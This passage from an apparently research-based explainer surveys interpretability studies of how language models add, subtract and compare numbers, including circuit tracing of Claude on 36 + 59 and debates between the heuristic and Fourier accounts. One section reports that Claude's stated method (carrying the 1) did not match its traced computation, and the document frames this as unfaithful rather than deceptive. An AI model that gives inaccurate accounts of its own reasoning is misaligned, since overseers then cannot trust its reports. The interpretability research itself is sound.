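The model may not use that information to add, though, because a probe only shows that the information is present. The probe was also almost perfect for remainders after division by 3 in Llama-3-8B, but Arora and colleagues found no neuron in a closely related model that reliably tracked a sum's remainder after division by 3. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B clearly represents the 12 months as a circle but doesn't appear to go round it to answer the question.

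Patching and ablation show that models use circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and some longer ones, but several procedures could use the same circle. A network could read the last digits of 27 and 38 from the circle with period 10, look up a stored answer for 7 and 8, and write 5 back onto the circle. It would contain the same waves as a network that adds the angles, and removing the circle would do the same damage. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the neurons that combine the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the group with period 5 has only six known neurons for 25 possible pairs of remainders, so each pair can't have its own neuron.

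## The case for several parallel pathways

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, seems to store answers for pairs of last digits. Anthropic researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found that one set of parts estimates the size of the sum while another looks up its last digit. Later parts combine the two results into 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and applies it to this sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the same parts in other kinds of text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts the result with two simpler possibilities, a memorized table of whole sums and the addition method taught in school.

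Because single neurons often have several unrelated roles, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLP layers. It uses 30 million "features", which work like neurons but are active much more rarely. On average, 235 are active on each token. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. They then discard the weak links and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the activity of those features inside Claude.

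### From 36 + 59 to 95

To find out what the features do, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. The grid shows every problem in this range for which the feature is active. A diagonal stripe means that the feature depends on the sum, and a regular pattern of dots means that it depends on the last digits of the two numbers.

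On 36 + 59, the two main paths contain features like these:

| Stage | Size of the answer | Last digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | it is near 57 | it ends in 9 |
| Combining the two | one near 36 plus one near 60 | one ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Describing the sum | it is near 92 | it ends in 5 |

There is also a path of intermediate precision. All three feed into features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

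An estimate and a last digit are together enough to give 95, though neither is enough alone. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The estimate can be rough, but an error of ten would give 85 or 105.

This procedure doesn't need a separate carrying step. Claude's last-digit path keeps only the 5 from 15, and the extra ten is already included in the estimate, which is based on the sizes of the full numbers.

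At least one other model seems to reach the approximate size of a sum before the exact answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers, on sums with results up to 520. The numbers read out at layer 28 were already roughly the right size, but the correct answer usually appeared around layers 35 to 40. This shows the order in which the information becomes readable, but it doesn't show that separate paths produce it.

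### Why the model needs table entries

Ameisen and colleagues call the features that combine the two numbers "lookup table" features. The one in the last-digit path responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, in either order, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. It works like one entry in the addition table that children memorize. A complete table of last digits needs 55 such entries if order doesn't matter, while a table of all the sums in the test needs 10,000.

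A feature could in theory skip this stage and detect the sum directly from the two numbers, but the way features work rules that out. Each one adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is high enough. Suppose that a feature is active when its total is above zero, and that p and q are the amounts it receives from the first and second numbers. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

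Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. A feature for sums of 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for those pairs must be positive. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature is active for a pair that doesn't sum to 5. The network can avoid this problem by first detecting particular pairs and then combining those that share a result. The researchers found this pattern in features that promote numbers ending in 5, which receive input from the feature for 6 and 9 and the feature for 7 and 8.

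The argument applies to any unit that sums its inputs in this way, including every feature in the substitute network. It applies less strictly to Llama's neurons, because each multiplies two quantities. Llama may therefore need fewer table entries than Claude appears to have.

Many of Claude's features resemble the range and modulo neurons of the bag of heuristics, and Ameisen and colleagues present their work as broadly agreeing with that of Nikankin and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues also show how the features connect. Simple features of the inputs feed table features, which feed features of the sum, and almost none of them represents the full answer until the last few layers. They call this a "Graph of Heuristics". Several paths run in parallel, but unlike a bag of heuristics, the graph has intermediate results in a definite order.

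### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the diagram, the researchers took one group of features in Claude at a time and set its activity to the negative of its normal value.

| Features suppressed | Effect on 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| A number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens and Claude answers 98 |
| A number ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens and Claude answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path weakens but the last-digit path does not |
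| 6 plus 9 | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | The answer spreads over a wider range |

The answer 98 has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Claude had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should produce 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. More importantly, they could damage either path and leave the other mostly intact. If Claude had stored 95 as a single entry for 36 + 59, they could not have damaged the last digit separately.

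The tests are coarse, however. The researchers usually changed several features at once, and they tried each change at different layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The diagram also makes much more detailed predictions about how each feature affects every other. These are generally fairly accurate one layer after a change but get much worse over many layers.

### What the tracing can miss

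The substitute network doesn't fully reproduce Claude's activity. Its average normalized error was 21.7%, and the diagrams include the error as inputs that nobody can interpret. Even if the network matched Claude's outputs perfectly, it could reach them through different steps. The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information attention heads move but not why they move it. The researchers chose examples where attention didn't seem crucial.

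Lindsey and colleagues report that the diagrams gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The result for 36 + 59 is therefore good evidence that these paths exist, but it can't rule out others.

Researchers can also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on examples from ordinary text, they thought a feature for 6 plus 9 detected sums ending in 5. They could correct the label only because they could test every sum in the range, and most of what a language model does can't be tested exhaustively.

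Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't check whether its features match real neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the two for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, using three public substitute networks. The features with strong effects on addition mostly matched the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found. Removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A weaker group of features matched the neurons less well, and the paper describes them as an artifact of how the substitute networks were trained. These results make it more likely that Claude's main features are real too, but they are a reason for caution about the minor ones.

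Arora and colleagues found their neurons for the last digit of the sum while looking for Claude's features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. However, they looked only for properties of the sum, not for entries such as 6 plus 9, so their study doesn't confirm the lookup table.

### Sums that don't look like sums

When Lindsey and colleagues looked at where else the feature for 6 plus 9 was active, they found it in texts with no plus sign:

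- **Astronomical measurements.** A table lists when each observation period starts and ends. One period starts at minute 6, and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.
- **Business costs.** A column of costs rises by nearly $9,000 a row. After $26,880, the next entry is $35,820.
- **Journal citations.** The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

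To test whether Claude uses the feature in the citation, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which would be expected if Claude were adding, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Like the neurons that Llama uses across symbols, code and word problems, this feature can't be a memory of one particular string of text. Swapping an addition feature changed Claude's predicted year for volume 36 of *Polymer* to 1998, which should not have happened if Claude had memorized the year as a separate fact. The prediction must depend at least partly on a component that handles addition in general.

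The swap is better evidence than the list of texts. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that tracks sums ending in 7, and an automatic description of it mentions years ending in 7 in text about American presidents. That neuron may promote numbers ending in 7 even when no addition is taking place. Claude's feature, by contrast, responds to the pair of digits being added, and changing the pair changed the result.

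Reuse doesn't show that Claude calculates 6 + 9, though. A person can memorize that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and use the fact in a bank statement or a timetable. The finding is evidence against a table of whole answers, but Claude could still be using a small table inside a larger computation. Whether that would make the whole computation table lookup is a separate question. Before adding, Claude also has to recognize that a citation calls for addition and find the two numbers, one of which isn't in the text. Lindsey and colleagues leave this large part of the task for future work.

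Claude can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. It completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. According to the diagram, the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards answering 9, but features that recognize the type of expression also direct the 9 into the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagram "suggestive" of a general strategy. If they are right, a table entry can supply an intermediate result, much as a memorized fact does in the school method.

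### How Claude says it added

The researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, with one path for the sum's size and another for its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic from texts in which people explain it, usually by the school method. It learned to add in a single pass because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever internal steps produced them, and nothing in training required the explanation to match those steps.

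So a model's description of its method is poor evidence of how it got an answer, at least when it gives the answer first. This doesn't mean Claude was being deceptive, which would require it to have access to the real method and hide it. The description was also partly right, since Claude does seem to use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Nothing in the diagram supports the carry, but the diagram is incomplete, so the evidence against a carry is weaker than the evidence for the two paths.

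We also can't infer much from the example about steps that a model writes out before it answers. If Claude first writes that 6 + 9 is 15 and carries the 1, those words become part of its input, and later passes can use them. The written steps may contribute to the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

### Errors in one digit

If separate parts of a model produce separate digits, one of them should sometimes fail while the others succeed. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found errors of this kind in Llama 3 8B. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, although the last two are much closer to 833.

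They tested this with 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer. The model had a similar problem comparing two numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when they differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, whereas a model that compared sizes directly should make the fewest errors for the hundreds.

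Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit of a number from the model's internal activity as a position on a circle. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, which, unlike Llama, processes numbers one digit at a time. Probes for digits in most other bases were right less than 20% of the time, with base 5 the main exception. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

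To see whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it "375 + 0 =" and moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the answer to 325. Across all the numbers from 0 to 999, such changes produced exactly the intended answer 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half the answers were close to it. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so changing the digits this way clearly has some effect. They acknowledge that the model may hold other representations of the same number, and some of the information may have moved elsewhere in the model before they changed it.

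These errors fit the idea of parallel paths, but they don't exactly match the paths found in Claude. If a model finds the right last digit and slightly misjudges the size, its answer should be 10 too high or too low. A slight misjudgment wouldn't turn 833 into 633, which looks more like an error in a hundreds digit computed separately. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since adding seven numbers in a single pass is much harder than adding two.

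### Replacing one digit

The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues described in *Modular Arithmetic* offer a more direct test. The researchers found each group by looking for neurons whose activity distinguished between additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the units group's activity with its activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, with the hundreds and tens of the first sum and the units of the second.

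With Llama 3 8B, the method changed the answer to exactly the intended one in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were 44–54% for OLMo 2 7B, another open model, and 15–33.5% for Llama 3 70B. When a model shifted towards a new answer, it was usually the one with only the chosen digit changed.

These groups are much less compact than the sets of neurons in other studies. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of them on average. The researchers tried several cutoffs for membership and reported the one that worked best for each group. The experiment shows that the model keeps the digits largely separate, but it doesn't identify a small mechanism for each one.

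The main experiments avoided carries, so Baeumel and colleagues separately tested what happens when a replaced digit should produce one. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if the units group passes on the carry and 572 if it doesn't. Across 200 pairs of this kind, the answers without the carry gained far more probability.

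For this pair, the result also fits separate handling of digits better than a rough estimate of size. An estimate near 578 combined with a last digit of 2 should favour 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. For other pairs the two accounts can predict the same answer, so the test doesn't rule out an estimate. Llama does get ordinary sums with carries right, so some part of it must supply the extra ten. Baeumel and colleagues think a separate mechanism does this, but they haven't found it.

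## Whether heuristics and Fourier algorithms are one mechanism described twice

Nikankin and colleagues studied nearly the same models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. Both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each examined a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. But Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that models trained on ordinary text "naturally learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms". *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which traces addition through a model's layers, sorts most of the earlier research into these two camps.

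Both groups may have found the same neurons and described them differently. Much of the evidence on addition fits that explanation, but the evidence on multiplication and division fits it much less well.

### One neuron, two vocabularies

Suppose that a neuron is active when a + b leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5, and inactive otherwise. In the vocabulary of Nikankin and colleagues, it is a modulo heuristic. But its activity repeats every 5 numbers, so it is also a sum of waves. Writing x for a + b:

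activation = 1/5 + 2/5 cos(2π(x − 3)/5) + 2/5 cos(4π(x − 3)/5)

When x is 83, both cosines are 1 and the activation is 1. When x is 84, the cosines are 0.31 and −0.81, and the activation is 0. The waves have periods of 5 and 2.5, two of the periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. A rule for odd sums needs only a constant and one wave with a period of 2.

A Fourier component can also look like a heuristic. Suppose that a neuron's activation is a smooth wave with a period of 10, cut off at zero, that peaks for sums ending in 3. The neuron is still 81% as active for sums ending in 2 or 4. But the labelling program that Nikankin and colleagues used considers only the problems on which a neuron is most active, which here are those with sums ending in 3. If the neuron also promotes numbers ending in 3 most strongly, the program will score it as a nearly perfect match for the rule "the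 result ends in 3". So many of the neurons that matched a heuristic could equally be Fourier components.

Range neurons correspond to slow waves, though more loosely. One slow wave has a broad hump, and adding several together makes the hump narrower. Matching a neuron that switches on at exactly 80 and off at exactly 90 would take many waves.

The way the neurons combine also has two descriptions. Take ten neurons of the smooth kind, one for each last digit, each of which promotes candidates in proportion to how close their last digit is to its own on the circle. Their combined support for a candidate c is proportional to

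cos(2π(a + b − c)/10)

This is the Clock algorithm's score for the circle with period 10. The small networks that add by majority vote rely on the same kind of cancellation.

If the ten neurons follow sharp rules instead, the discrete Fourier transform, a standard change of coordinates, converts their ten activations into ten wave strengths and back without loss. One strength is for a constant term, one is for a wave of period 2, and the other eight are for a sine and a cosine at each of the periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5. In this idealized case, the rules and the waves contain the same information.

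The closest real example is a pair of neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Feucht and colleagues found that their output vectors point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.997 in the part of the activity that carries the sum), but the even neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push in opposite directions. A researcher could call them two heuristics, or the two halves of one wave with a period of 2. The wave is imperfect because the even neuron responds only when both numbers are even, so it treats 46 + 36 and 47 + 35 differently, although both sums are 82.

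### 47 + 36 both ways

The sum 47 + 36 = 83 shows how closely the two descriptions can match:

| Rule about the sum | Period of the circle | Angle of 47 | Angle of 36 | Angle of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is odd | 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| It leaves 3 after division by 5 | 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° |
| It leaves 3 after division by 10 | 10 | 252° | 216° | 108° |
| It is between 80 and 90 | 100 | 169.2° | 129.6° | 298.8° |

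No single rule determines the answer, but together they do. The odd numbers between 80 and 90 are 81, 83, 85, 87 and 89, and only 83 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5. Any odd number that leaves 3 after division by 5 ends in 3, so the rule about division by 10 is redundant. That redundancy, which the circles also have, protects the answer if another rule fails.

The two methods score wrong answers differently. In the next table, each rule gives one point to every number that fits it, and each circle gives every number the cosine of its angular distance from the sum.

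| Candidate | Points from the rules | Score from the circles |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 73 | 3 | 3.81 |
| 81 | 2 | 1.49 |
| 88 | 2 | −0.05 |
| 84 | 1 | 1.12 |

Both methods give 83 the highest score and 73 the next highest in the table. But a sharp rule adds nothing to the score of a near miss, whereas a wave raises the scores of the right answer's neighbours and lowers those of numbers on the opposite side of its circle. The rules therefore rank 88 above 84, and the circles reverse that order. A real model would weight its rules or circles unequally, but the logits it gives to wrong answers could still help show which description is more accurate.

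### What is hard to translate

A sum of enough waves can reproduce any pattern on a finite grid of problems, so being able to translate a heuristic into waves is little evidence that the two accounts match. They match only if a few waves, with periods that many neurons share, are enough to reproduce the heuristic.

Digit patterns vary in how well they pass this test. "Ends in 8" needs only the circles for the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues count remainders after division by 10 and 100 as digit patterns, so this type includes some of the easiest rules to translate. It also includes patterns like a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, as in 142. Adding a slow wave to a fast one doesn't produce that pattern, because the neuron has to respond to the two digits together.

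A neuron for identical operands is harder to translate. It is active for 47 and 47 but not for 47 and 46, so its activity forms a single thin line on the grid. Describing that line requires waves of every frequency in a − b, all equally strong. The formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons contain waves only in a, b and a + b.

Rules for remainders after division by 7 or 13 don't fit the Fourier account either, because the periods that Feucht and colleagues found all divide 100. But the results of Arora and colleagues already cast doubt on those labels.

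Nikankin and colleagues also found that many important neurons matter for only one operator. The Clock algorithm would require some separation between operators, because a model has to subtract angles for subtraction instead of adding them. For 47 − 36, the angles on the circle with period 10 give 252° − 216° = 36°, the position of 1. The neurons that combine the numbers might therefore differ between addition and subtraction, but the neurons that turn the result into logits could be the same. So neurons that matter for only one operator are a problem for the Fourier account mainly if they are common in the last layers.

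The Fourier account is also incomplete for addition itself. The formulas for GPT-J's neurons preserved only about 75% of the neurons' performance, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm could be "one method of an ensemble".

The account is weakest for multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their test of replacement vectors in GPT-J on other tasks too. The table gives each replacement's effect as a share of the full vector's:

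| Task | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| a ÷ 5 (whole-number division) | 83% | 96% | 83% |

For division, the helix did no better than the polynomial, which contains no waves. Except for the first, these tasks use a fixed second number, so they test how the model represents *a* rather than how it combines two numbers.

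Adding angles gives a sum, so multiplication and division need different steps. On the circle with period 10, the angles of 7 and 6 add up to the angle of 3, which is the last digit of 13 but not of 42. The last digit of a product still depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but this isn't true of whole-number division. For example, 45 ÷ 5 is 9 and 35 ÷ 5 is 7, although 45 and 35 both end in 5. Rules about ranges therefore suit division better.

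Waves could still be a useful way to represent answers that a model reaches by some other method. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's accuracy on arithmetic from how closely its representation of the output follows sine waves.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues called the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues had found "only a partial view" of arithmetic, because the models also use other features, and their neurons combine all of these into heuristics. This account is plausible for division. For addition, it leaves open whether heuristics and Fourier algorithms are one mechanism, because heuristics built from Fourier features might together do exactly what the Clock algorithm does.

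### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, such as adding 47 and 36 to get 83. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps or, in a neural network, the neurons. Heuristic neurons and the Clock algorithm could both be real if the neurons implement the algorithm.

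However, Nikankin and colleagues went beyond describing an implementation and concluded that the heuristics are unrelated and that the models may have no single, cohesive algorithm. The behavior of individual neurons can't establish that by itself, because each transistor in a pocket calculator also follows a narrow rule, and the calculator still runs an algorithm. To settle this, researchers need a criterion for when a collection of parts implements an algorithm.

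Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer one. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for how each depends on the others. For addition, the variables could be the two numbers, their sum S, and an answer that depends on S. A researcher then looks for a translation from the network's activity to these variables. The network implements the algorithm if, for every change that the translation covers,

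translation of (the network after the change) = the algorithm after the translated change

For example, a researcher could run a model on 47 + 36 and replace the activity that represents S with the activity from 20 + 41. In the algorithm, S becomes 61, so the model should answer 61. Activation patching is a test of this kind. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such tests succeed for all its variables.

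The activity that represents S doesn't have to belong to its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find the results of the within-pair comparisons in any group of neurons, but found them after rotating the activation space, which mixes the neurons' activations into new coordinates.

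Turning ten last-digit neurons into waves is the same sort of change. Researchers may therefore see rules when they examine neurons one at a time and waves when they look for directions that involve many neurons.

### When several explanations fit

Allowing changes of coordinates makes it easier to find an algorithm that isn't really there. Geiger and colleagues discuss an extreme case, proved by Sutter and colleagues in 2025. If researchers may use any change of coordinates, however complicated, then a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task, given fairly weak assumptions about the network. By that standard, Llama could count as using the Clock algorithm and the school method at once. The changes of coordinates in the proof are so contrived that Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them in practice, and most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations.

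Stricter standards don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also looked in the network for two different XOR algorithms, and both passed every intervention test.

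When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates made no further difference. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear how ambiguous their circuits are.

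Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. Heuristic neurons and angle addition can pass as explanations at different levels, but that doesn't reconcile "the model has no algorithm" with "the model uses the Clock algorithm". The researchers also cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Sharp rules and smooth waves, however, make different predictions, such as the scores for 84 and 88, so an experiment could choose between them.

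Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar ambiguity in real language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using sets of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, as if each had specialized. But connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to keep at least 99% of their performance. They also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

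Because of this result, neurons that matter for only one operator are weaker evidence that addition and subtraction use different mechanisms. A stronger test would keep the neurons chosen for subtraction, ablate the others in those layers, and check whether the model can still add. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, so individual neurons may behave differently.

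### Heuristics that add up to an exact rule

Part of the disagreement comes from two different definitions of "heuristic". Nikankin and colleagues define a heuristic by what a neuron does. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* defines it by the task, as a simple rule that gives the wrong answer for at least some inputs. For example, "choose the larger number" and "choose the larger unit" are both heuristics for deciding whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger.

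The exact rule for this task combines the same two comparisons. With logarithms to base 10, and units measured in metres, it is

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The result is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. Each comparison is a heuristic if a model relies on it alone, but their sum always gives the right answer. A model that added them accurately would be using a bag of heuristics and an exact algorithm at the same time.

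The models in the study don't seem to do this. For pairs of nearly equal length, the exact result of the formula accounted for only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, preferred one length over the other. The sizes of the two brackets, taken separately, accounted for 6%, but their signs alone accounted for 76%. So the model's preference mostly reflects which number is larger and which unit is larger, and the model often fails when these conflict. The 76% is better evidence than the 2%, because the formula gives almost the same result for all nearly equal lengths and so would account for little of the variation anyway.

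The researchers say they have shown only which description better predicts the model's behaviour, and don't claim to have found its actual mechanism. They say that heuristics and exact computation may exist in the same model. The same approach would work for addition. Researchers could fit sharp rules and smooth waves to a model's logits for every candidate answer, then compare how well each predicts the logits for new sums.

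### Tests that could separate the views

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system does in cases researchers didn't use to find the explanation. Researchers could apply this standard to addition with three kinds of test.

One is to look for a single stored sum that researchers can swap. A strict bag of heuristics has no such sum, because each neuron detects its own property and raises the logits of particular number tokens. In the Clock algorithm, the position of a + b on the circles is an intermediate result that later layers use. The transfers between sums and calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B are evidence for a stored sum, because moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February, not 14. Neurons that only raised the logit of the token "14" would not have made February more likely. Feucht and colleagues had also located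 the relevant directions separately for each task, so the transfers were new cases of the kind that Geiger and colleagues ask for.

Another test is whether the neurons cover all remainders evenly. A circle with period 10 is useful for addition only if the model can reach all ten positions on it. A bag of heuristics doesn't need even coverage, so training could produce a strong rule for sums ending in 0 and a weak one for sums ending in 7. Researchers could add up the outputs of all neurons with a given period for every sum, and measure how far each total is from the correct position. Small errors for every remainder would favour the Fourier account, while large errors for some would favour the bag of heuristics. The evidence is mixed. Arora and colleagues found neurons for all ten last digits, but the even-sum neuron that doesn't respond to two odd numbers looks like a gap.

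Feucht and colleagues applied the same selection method to each task separately and found 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for hours, months and weekdays were among the 28 for addition. Rules that the model had learned separately for each task would be unlikely to overlap so much. But a heuristic can also serve several tasks. Llama-3-8B, for example, shares neurons across symbols, code and word problems.

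Subtraction would be a harder test of reuse, because the model would have to move around the same circles in the opposite direction. Feucht and colleagues' calendar questions only required counting forwards. Asking which month comes four months before July would show whether the model also uses the 28 neurons for subtraction. If it does, it would be harder to argue that each operator has its own set of rules. If it uses other neurons instead, that would support the separate circuits that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

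## How far each mechanism extends, and which rule it follows

School addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step in every column. A model that has learned an algorithm for addition should therefore be able to add longer numbers than those common in its training data, so a model's failures on long numbers are evidence about what it has learned.

The known mechanisms for single-pass arithmetic don't extend very far by themselves. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 doesn't help with 5,226 − 68. The longest circle known in Llama-3.1-8B repeats every 100 numbers, so the circles alone can't distinguish 5,158 from 5,258. Llama 3 also splits numbers above 999 into several tokens. To add long numbers, a model has to apply its mechanism repeatedly and pass carries from one part of the answer to the next.

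A model can have the rule for addition and still fail on long sums, because slips accumulate, as they do for people. Someone who gets each column right 99% of the time will get 82% of 20-digit sums right, but only 37% of 100-digit sums. The pattern of errors is more informative than overall accuracy. If a model applies a general rule unreliably, it should make the same kinds of mistake at every length, and its accuracy should fall gradually. If its method only works for familiar lengths, accuracy should collapse just beyond them.

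### Carries from left to right

Language models that answer without written working have to anticipate carries, as the small networks did. In 147 + 255 = 402, the answer begins with 4 only because a carry from the units passes through the tens. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that language models look only one column ahead. Such a model chooses the first digit using the sum of the tens, which is 9, but not the carry from the units, so it has to guess between 3 and 4.

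In tests of Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which write one digit per token, the models usually got the first digit right when the tens digits added up to 8 or less, or to 10 or more, but struggled when the total was 9. While Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were producing the hundreds digit, a probe could recover the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

One-digit lookahead doesn't fully describe the best of these models. It can give the right first digit at most about 95% of the time, because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, the only ambiguous column total. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, but they treat all 19 possible totals as equally common. Mistral-7B (94.0%) and Gemma-2-2B (92.2%) stay below 95%, but Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%, so it probably uses some information from the units.

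Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so it avoids the problem within a token but not between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634. A carry that started in the hundreds, as in 111,721 + 111,435, reduced accuracy much less.

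Looking one column ahead is a heuristic because it fails on some inputs, but it works the same way in every column, however long the number is. It resembles the carrying algorithm, except that it doesn't follow chains of carries beyond that one column. Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn to follow longer chains, so the limit doesn't come from the transformer design itself.

### A carry with noise in it

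Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain similar errors in another way. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three 10-digit numbers to add, and examined its final layer as it wrote the answers one digit at a time. On their account, the model works with two quantities. One is the sum of the digits in the current column. The other is a continuous value for the carry:

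carry value = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + s₃/1000 + …

Here s₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, s₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. Rounding the carry value down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry value is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry makes the digit 6.

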